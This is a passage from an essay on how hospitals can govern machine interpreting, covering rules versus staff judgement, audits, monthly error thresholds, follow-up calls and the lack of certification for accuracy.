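Staff don't necessarily gain that knowledge from practice, since they may never find out about an error. In Vieira's survey, 82% of users said they would choose to use machine translation again, and 62% disagreed that it had brought more risks than benefits. They may have been right, but most had no way to check. Staff can judge well only if managers give them the error rates for each language and the real waiting time for an interpreter.

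### What rules can do that good judgement can't

Even a nurse with excellent judgement can't provide an interpreter at midnight if none is available. A rule that obliges the hospital to offer one gives her something to cite when a manager refuses to pay for a phone service. It also protects patients whose nurse has poor judgement or whose hospital cares mainly about cost, whereas relying on virtue alone would leave patients dependent on the character of people they didn't choose. If something goes wrong, the rule helps a court decide who is liable.

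Rules are therefore best seen as a minimum. It is dangerous to treat compliance as proof that a use is safe, or to set rules so strict that some people get no interpreting. Suppose a hospital bans all automatic interpreting, and a Dinka speaker arrives at night with stomach pain when no interpreter is answering calls. The nurse can obey the ban and learn very little, or secretly interpret with her phone and leave that out of the notes. Using the phone may be better for this patient, but the next shift won't know that "no previous operations" came from a machine.

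Lack of interpreting does serious harm. Wang cites a 2023 BBC investigation, which found that interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases in England between 2018 and 2022 in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries. The figure covers interpreting services in general, so it doesn't measure machine errors or show that machines would have prevented the harm. It does suggest that banning machine interpreting is dangerous unless the hospital also provides enough human interpreters.

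A better rule would let the nurse start with the app in an emergency, as long as she called an interpreter at the same time and marked in the notes which answers the app had interpreted.

### What responsible use adds

A hospital that wants to do more than comply has to find out what happens in its own conversations. It can start by testing the system in every language and for every task it plans to allow. A good result for booking appointments in Polish doesn't justify using the system to explain drugs in Polish or to book appointments in Burmese. The hospital should keep the test recordings and run them through the system again whenever the vendor updates the software, because an update that improves one language may make another worse.

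Qualified interpreters should regularly check a random sample of real conversations. Incident reports can't replace these checks, because staff report only what they notice. A month without reports could mean that the app made no serious errors or that nobody recognised them. Even a random sample of recordings may not represent all patients, since the hospital has to ask patients before it records them, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

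Follow-up calls would catch some of what the recordings miss. An interpreter would phone a few patients the day after a conversation and ask what the staff told them to do. If a patient describes the wrong dose, the interpreter can correct it immediately.

Staff also need an easy way to report problems without fear of punishment. A nurse who expects a reprimand for using her own phone won't mention that it mistranslated a dose. Vieira recommends that organisations openly acknowledge that staff may use these tools, address them in training and policy, and protect the budget for professional language services. Protecting the budget matters because a hospital can't act on bad results if it has cancelled its interpreting contract.

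Wang adds that organisations should publish audit results separately for each language, and that contracts should state who is responsible for harm. He also wants the people who use these tools to help design and evaluate them. In a hospital, patients who need interpreting could help decide which tasks the machine may handle and what counts as a serious error. A patient who lost a day's wages to attend an appointment may consider a wrong time a serious error, even if a manager considers it trivial.

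### One hospital's monthly checks

A hypothetical hospital allows automatic interpreting for bookings, directions and simple requests on the ward, and as a stopgap in emergencies. The limits below are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to justify its own.

The hospital decides that no more than 2% of routine conversations may contain a serious error, meaning one that could lead someone to do something harmful. Before it approves a language, it needs enough trial conversations to show that the rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* conversations would be 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 149, so for each language the hospital requires 149 trial conversations without a serious error.

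Once the language is in use, an interpreter checks 60 randomly chosen recordings a month, and the hospital pauses the language if there are three or more serious errors. If the true error rate had risen to 10%, this rule would catch it in about 95% of months. But a language exactly at the 2% limit would also be paused in about 12% of months by chance. The hospital therefore checks another 100 recordings and withdraws the language only if they contain five or more serious errors. This second check would lead to withdrawal about 98% of the time at an error rate of 10%, and about 5% of the time at 2%.

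| Measured each month | Where the figures come from | Result that stops or limits the use |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in each language | 60 random recordings | Three or more pause the language; five or more in the next 100 end its use |
| Harm to patients | Incident reports, complaints and follow-up calls | One confirmed injury from a mistranslation stops that task in every language until an investigation is complete |
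| Use for forbidden tasks | The same recordings | One consent conversation leads to an inquiry; a second in the same ward ends use there |
| Handover time | Call records, by language and hour | If more than one in ten takes over ten minutes, routine use ends for those languages and hours |
| Waits after refusing the machine | Interpreter bookings | A median above 30 minutes suspends routine use until the hospital has added interpreters |
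| Use of free apps | Anonymous staff questionnaire | A rise leads the hospital to make approved tools and interpreters easier to reach |

If staff use free apps more, the hospital keeps the approved product, because withdrawing it would probably push even more of them towards their phones. The hospital withdraws the product if handovers to human interpreters are slow, because it allowed the machine partly on the assumption that staff could replace it quickly.

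Checking 60 recordings per language takes ten hours if each needs ten minutes, and the hospital should count that time as part of the machine's cost. The checks also work badly for rare languages. With only ten trial conversations a month in Burmese, the hospital would need about 15 months to reach 149 conversations, and the software would probably change by then. The hospital shouldn't approve the software for Burmese just because it has no evidence of failure. It could instead pay Burmese speakers to act out conversations, share results with other hospitals or keep using human interpreters.

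If a month's results breach the limit set for a language, someone outside the department that saves money on interpreting should have the power to stop machine interpreting in that language the same day. Otherwise, the only response may be a meeting about whether the limit was too strict.

### Certification and standards

A certificate would spare each hospital some of this work, but in July 2024 none existed for automatic interpreting. In GALA's article on high-risk scenarios, Fantinuoli contrasted this lack with the rigorous testing that many devices in hospitals and courts undergo. He doubted that anyone yet knew enough to set clear error margins for speech translation, and questioned whether it was possible.

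He called for standards that depend on the use. Most uses would need no certificate, but high-stakes ones would. Few people or institutions know enough about both software and human communication to write such standards. Writing them also requires agreement on what good interpreting is, and researchers still disagree. The technical specifications that the SAFE AI Task Force has announced could help buyers compare products, but they won't amount to certification unless an independent body tests products against them.

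Fantinuoli notes that outside bodies can vet a provider's data policies, and vendors can already obtain certificates for this. A hospital may therefore see the word "certified" in a brochure and assume that someone has tested the translations, when an auditor has checked only how the company stores audio. Data security and accuracy both matter, but secure storage doesn't prevent errors such as a mistranslated dose.

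If a vendor claims its product is certified for interpreting, the hospital should ask who tested it, against which standard, and which version, languages and tasks the test covered. A certificate for appointment bookings in Spanish would not cover a Burmese-speaking patient's discharge, and it might no longer cover the Spanish bookings after the next update.
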